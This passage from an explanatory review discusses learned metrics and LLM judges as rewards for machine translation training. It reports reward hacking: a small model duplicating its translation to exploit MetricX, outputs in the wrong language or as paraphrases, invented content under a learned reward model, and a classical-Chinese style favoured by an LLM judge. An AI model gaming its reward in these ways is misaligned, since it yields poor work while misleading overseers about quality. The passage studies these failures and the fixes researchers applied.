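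BLEURT, another learned metric, compares the translation with a reference. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, explain that its developers first trained the language model BERT on artificial examples to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU, and then on human ratings from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) for 2017 to 2019.

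Shu and colleagues expected two benefits from using a metric trained on human ratings as the reward. The more important was that it might shift the model towards what people value in a translation. The metric could also give useful feedback on words that have no match in the reference, where BLEU treats a good synonym and a serious mistake alike.

### The first evidence in favour

Shu and colleagues tested this on translation into English from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese. They took ordinary supervised models and trained them further, either on smoothed BLEU or on BLEURT. Each training step worked as follows:

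1. The model writes 10 candidate translations with beam search.
2. The metric scores all 10.
3. Training compares the candidate with the highest reward and the one with the lowest, and ignores the rest.

The loss is

L = max(0, m − s(best) + s(worst))

where s is the translation model's own score for a candidate and m is a margin. If the model already scores the best candidate higher than the worst by at least m, nothing changes. Otherwise training raises the first score and lowers the second. Using two candidates instead of all 10 saves memory, which matters when the reward is itself a large network. An earlier version of this loss lowered the most probable competitor instead of the worst candidate. That made training on BLEURT unstable, because the most probable competitor was sometimes a good translation.

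Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT scores by more than 10% for all four languages but lowered BLEU scores. In the human evaluation, the BLEURT-trained models tended to convey more of the meaning and leave out less of the source. At Google in 2016, by contrast, BLEU rose while human ratings stayed flat.

Training on BLEU brought only small gains, even when measured by BLEU. Beam search produces very similar candidates, and when two of them differ only in words that don't match the reference, they often get the same BLEU score, so the model has little to learn from.

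Shu and colleagues had wondered whether the model would learn to get high BLEURT scores with meaningless text. It didn't, but Yan, Wang and colleagues later reported "universal translations", texts that BLEURT scores highly whatever sentence they are supposed to translate. Their paper, *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation systems on a range of metrics to expose biases that are hard to find in a neural network.

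The two results are compatible. Shu and colleagues' method mostly reorders translations that beam search already finds, and they kept the version of the model that scored best on validation data. Strange outputs are therefore less likely than with a method that searches more widely for a high score.

### BLEU, COMETKiwi or both

The most direct recent comparison is *MT-R1-Zero*, by Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to translate between Chinese and English, using 13,130 training examples. They used GRPO with eight outputs per prompt and no KL penalty.

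The model had to write its reasoning first and then the translation, each between its own pair of tags. An output in the wrong format got a reward of −3, and one in the right format got 1 plus a quality score, which was BLEU, COMETKiwi or their sum. The table shows the results for the larger model, with all scores out of 100. xCOMET is a learned metric that was not part of any reward.

| Reward | Chinese–English: BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | English–Chinese: BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
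|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Sum | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Each metric rose when it was used as the reward. Training on BLEU lowered both learned metrics for Chinese–English and barely raised xCOMET for English–Chinese. Training on COMETKiwi lowered BLEU in both directions, by 8 points for English–Chinese.

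Surprisingly, training on the sum led to higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU alone, in both directions and for both model sizes. This is possibly because COMETKiwi supplied a useful signal where differences in BLEU were due to chance matches with the reference.

However, a simple sum doesn't give the two metrics equal influence. Suppose one output has a BLEU of 0.20 and a COMETKiwi of 0.72, and another has 0.35 and 0.66. The sums are 0.92 and 1.01, so training favours the second output even though its COMETKiwi score is lower. The metric that varies more within a group has more influence, and GRPO's standardisation doesn't change this.

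Feng and colleagues also tested the larger models on three translation directions that were not in the training data. The average xCOMET score was 76.6 for the model trained on BLEU, 82.4 for the one trained on COMETKiwi and 82.0 for the one trained on the sum of the two. The BLEU-trained model did worse than Qwen's own assistant version, a general-purpose model of the same size, which scored 78.5.

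Reinforcement learning also beat supervised training here. With supervised training, the larger model scored 84.80 on xCOMET for Chinese–English and 74.29 for English–Chinese, about 1.4 and 2.1 points below the model trained on the sum.

All of these comparisons rely on automatic metrics, and the main results include no human ratings, so the COMETKiwi-trained model is hard to judge. Its 8-point loss in BLEU could mean that its translations use good wordings that aren't in the reference, or that training exploited a weakness in COMETKiwi. The rise in xCOMET supports the first explanation, but the two COMET metrics belong to the same family and may share weaknesses.

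Feng and colleagues highlight that the model trained on the sum averaged 62.25 over the three metrics for English–Chinese, against 61.86 for GPT-4o. But two of those metrics were in the model's reward, and GPT-4o scored higher on BLEU, so the average is weak evidence that the smaller model translates better.

### COMET as the only quality reward

In *R1-T1*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reference-based COMET as a reward, but had to change the score before it worked. Their version of COMET gave negative scores to poor translations, while an output in the wrong format earned no format reward. The model could therefore avoid a very low reward on a difficult sentence by breaking the format. They fixed this by replacing negative scores with zero.

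They also rounded the score to three decimal places, because they thought a continuous reward could make training unstable. Rounding this finely probably changes little, since about a thousand possible rewards remain between 0 and 1. Setting negative scores to zero has a clearer drawback, because a poor translation and a terrible one can then get the same reward.

The gains over supervised training on the same kind of data were small. The average COMET score rose from 0.623 to 0.626 on the six languages in the training data, and from 0.508 to 0.521 when translating to or from other languages. English–Chinese literary text improved more, from 0.179 to 0.322. He and colleagues had also used COMET as the metric in training, so even the larger gain doesn't establish that readers would prefer the translations.

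### Literary translation

Wang, Meng and Zhou (2025), in *Deep Reasoning Translation via Reinforcement Learning*, rejected BLEU, BLEURT, COMET and COMETKiwi as rewards for literary translation. The first three need reference translations, and good literary ones are hard to collect. COMETKiwi needs no references, but its scores correlate poorly with human judgement on literature. They also cite a comparison in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 translated better than DeepSeek-V3 but got a lower COMET score.

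DeepTrans, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, was trained with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. DeepSeek-V3 read the source and the translation, then scored the translation out of 100 against written criteria, with a bonus for detailed reasoning. When GPT-4o judged the model's translations of sentences from English literature, its score rose from 3.62 before this training to 4.21 out of 5 after it.

The judge had its own bias. After 300 training steps, the model was translating ordinary modern prose into classical Chinese. Its translation of the line "The note was rather short," from an O. Henry story, added that the note, though brief, had already told of a thousand feelings. This style was a local optimum, meaning that it earned more reward than slight variations on it. The model later found a style that earned more, and by step 450 its translation no longer mentioned the thousand feelings.

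Wang and colleagues found that the judge's scoring scale affected the result. With a 3-point scale, the model was still writing classical verse after 600 steps. They suggest that small improvements didn't change such a coarse score, so moving away from the style didn't raise the reward.

A metric that is too weak to train on can still reveal a problem that the reward does not, as COMETKiwi did here. Its score fell sharply as the classical style took over and recovered when the style faded. The GPT-4o judges, one of which used the same criteria as the reward, still rated the model at step 300 above its starting point.

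### How models exploited a learned metric

The most detailed record of reward hacking in translation is in *Mending the Holes*, by Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026). They wanted to improve translation for languages with few human translations, so they trained on source sentences alone. The reward was MetricX, a learned metric from Google that works with or without a reference translation. Its scores run from −25 to 0, and higher is better.

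One test sentence says that the head of the company Ring started it after he couldn't hear his doorbell from the workshop in his garage. The task was to translate it into Chinese. MetricX gave these scores to three bad outputs:

- A Chinese version that invents a business model, in which the company used doorbells to attract customers, scored −3.70.
- A translation into Japanese scored −3.59.
- A paraphrase in English, with no translation at all, scored −0.66.

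All three are near the top of the scale, and the output that isn't a translation scored highest. It is easy to see why a metric that compares the meaning of the source and the output would favour a paraphrase in the same language.

A Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to write its translation, add a label announcing a Chinese translation, and then write the same translation again. It did this in every output, though larger models didn't learn this behaviour. MetricX receives its texts joined into one input, and Liu and colleagues think it treated the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matched perfectly.

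Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in two ways. First, a language-identification program checks the output, and anything in the wrong language gets −25. Second, they added a word-alignment score, which measures how well the words of the source and the output correspond. A multilingual network represents each word as a list of numbers, and a source word and an output word count as a pair if they are similar enough in both directions. If the source has m words, the output has n and there are k pairs, the score is

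F1 = 2k / (m + n)

Suppose nine word pairs link a 10-word source to its translation. A 10-word translation scores 0.90, while a 16-word translation with six invented words scores 0.69. Liu and colleagues multiply this score by 20 before adding it to MetricX, so the invented words lower the total by about 4.2 points.

The table shows how each part of the reward affected LLaMAX, a translation model with 8 billion parameters. The last two columns cover translation from the main test languages into about a hundred others, and any output in the wrong language gets the worst possible xCOMET score.

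| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

Training on MetricX alone ruined the model, and adding the language check repaired most of the damage. But the third version still wrote too much compared with the human references, which averaged 62 tokens. It nevertheless had the highest xCOMET score of the four, even though its spBLEU, a form of BLEU that counts pieces of words, was lower than before training.

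Liu and colleagues used spBLEU to choose which language directions to train on and how much weight to give word alignment, but did not include it in the reward. Raising the alignment weight from 0 to 20 improved spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 on validation data, while xCOMET fell slightly. They trusted spBLEU more than xCOMET because it follows fixed rules and because the training was already optimising a neural metric.

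Human evaluation also indicates that the repaired reward improved translation. Native speakers preferred the trained LLaMAX model in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese comparisons and the original in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. A Gemini model with access to reference translations gave the trained model an average score of 67 out of 100, compared with 57 for the original, across more than 1,400 language directions.

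Some of the improvement didn't require reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues also sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest repaired reward and used it for supervised training. This achieved about 70% of reinforcement learning's gain in spBLEU, but only 36% of its gain in xCOMET.

### BLEU as a restraint

*RIVAL* does use BLEU in the reward. Its researchers, mostly at the video company Bilibili, wanted to translate colloquial Chinese subtitles into English. They trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of a much smaller Qwen model, and it reached 99.5% accuracy. They then trained the Qwen model on this reward.

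The reward rose steadily, but the Qwen model began adding content that wasn't in the source. According to GPT-4o, the gap between its translations and the target translations first narrowed, then widened again. The reward model had learned to recognise the Qwen model's original mistakes, and it became much less reliable once the Qwen model started making new ones.

The researchers' main remedy was to retrain the reward model on the translator's latest outputs after each round of reinforcement learning. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4o's average rating of the subtitles was 3.13 before training, 3.46 after ordinary supervised training and 3.26 after the first round of reinforcement learning. It rose to 3.68 after the second round but fell to 3.53 after the third, so retraining the reward model alone didn't keep the translator improving.

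For a separate experiment on WMT data, they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. This version estimates BLEU from the source and the translation, so it needs references only during its own training. The table compares the two versions after three rounds.

| Training | English–Chinese: BLEU | COMETKiwi | Chinese–English: BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 |
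| Supervised | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 |
| Reward model without BLEU | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 |
| Reward model with predicted BLEU | 39.39 | 72.60 | 33.42 | 73.61 |

Predicting BLEU raised BLEU by 9.3 and 6.7 points and slightly raised COMETKiwi, so the restraint seems to have had no downside in these two directions. For translation between English and German, which was not part of the training, the version with predicted BLEU still scored 1.3 and 0.4 BLEU points higher than the version without it, but slightly lower on COMETKiwi.

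The experiment did not test the most important question, whether predicted BLEU would have stopped the model from inventing content. The researchers left BLEU out of the subtitle reward, partly because the subtitle references came from GPT-4o.

### Rewards for each token

Learned metrics also offer an alternative to shaped BLEU rewards for assigning credit to individual words.

xCOMET marks the parts of a translation that it identifies as errors and estimates how serious they are. Miguel Moura Ramos and colleagues (2025) turned these marks into token-level rewards, with larger penalties for more serious errors. If xCOMET marked "is" as an error in "the cat is on the mat", training would penalise that token and leave the other five alone. Liu and colleagues report that this approach brought more benefit than feedback on whole sentences.

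Token-level rewards are only as accurate as the error marks they are based on. If xCOMET fails to mark an invented clause, every token in that clause gets a good reward. Omissions are also a problem, because a missing "not" leaves no wrong token to penalise.

### Evaluating a model on its own reward

Training on a learned metric makes that metric less useful for evaluation, and may do the same to related metrics. Liu and colleagues cite work by José Pombal and colleagues (2025) on systems that use a metric to choose among possible translations. Evaluating the chosen translations with the same metric or a related one can severely distort the scores and make them agree less with human judgement.

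The 2025 WMT results fit this pattern, because COMET-22 ranked translation systems more accurately once the organisers left out those that had probably been trained on a metric.

### Cost, references and inspection

The table compares BLEU with the two kinds of learned metric.

| | BLEU | Learned, with a reference (COMET, BLEURT) | Learned, without a reference (COMETKiwi, MetricX) |
|---|---|---|---|
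| Needs a reference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation | Counting, under 1 ms per output with sacreBLEU | A neural network, usually on a GPU | A neural network, usually on a GPU |
| Ways to get an undeserved high score | Matching the wording but not the meaning; adjusting the length | Universal translations (BLEURT) | Wrong language, paraphrased source, invented content, repeated output (MetricX) |
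| Inspection | Anyone can list the matching n-grams | The score has no simple explanation | The score has no simple explanation |

The extra computation need not be a serious obstacle. Feng and colleagues trained each model in about 13 hours on four GPUs. Using a large language model as the judge takes much more computation. DeepTrans took about 2,000 GPU-hours and used half of its 16 GPUs only to run the judge.

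Doing without references is a bigger advantage, because it allows training on any text in the source language, but it also removes a safeguard. If a model produces Japanese or English when it should produce Chinese, the output shares almost nothing with a Chinese reference except names and numbers, so its BLEU score would be near zero. Without references, Liu and colleagues had to add a separate program to catch this mistake.

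BLEU's faults are also easier to predict, because a short calculation like the earlier one for the drug sentences can reveal them before training begins. Nobody could have worked out from MetricX's design how often a model would switch languages. Liu and colleagues discovered MetricX's weaknesses by training models on it and reading their output.
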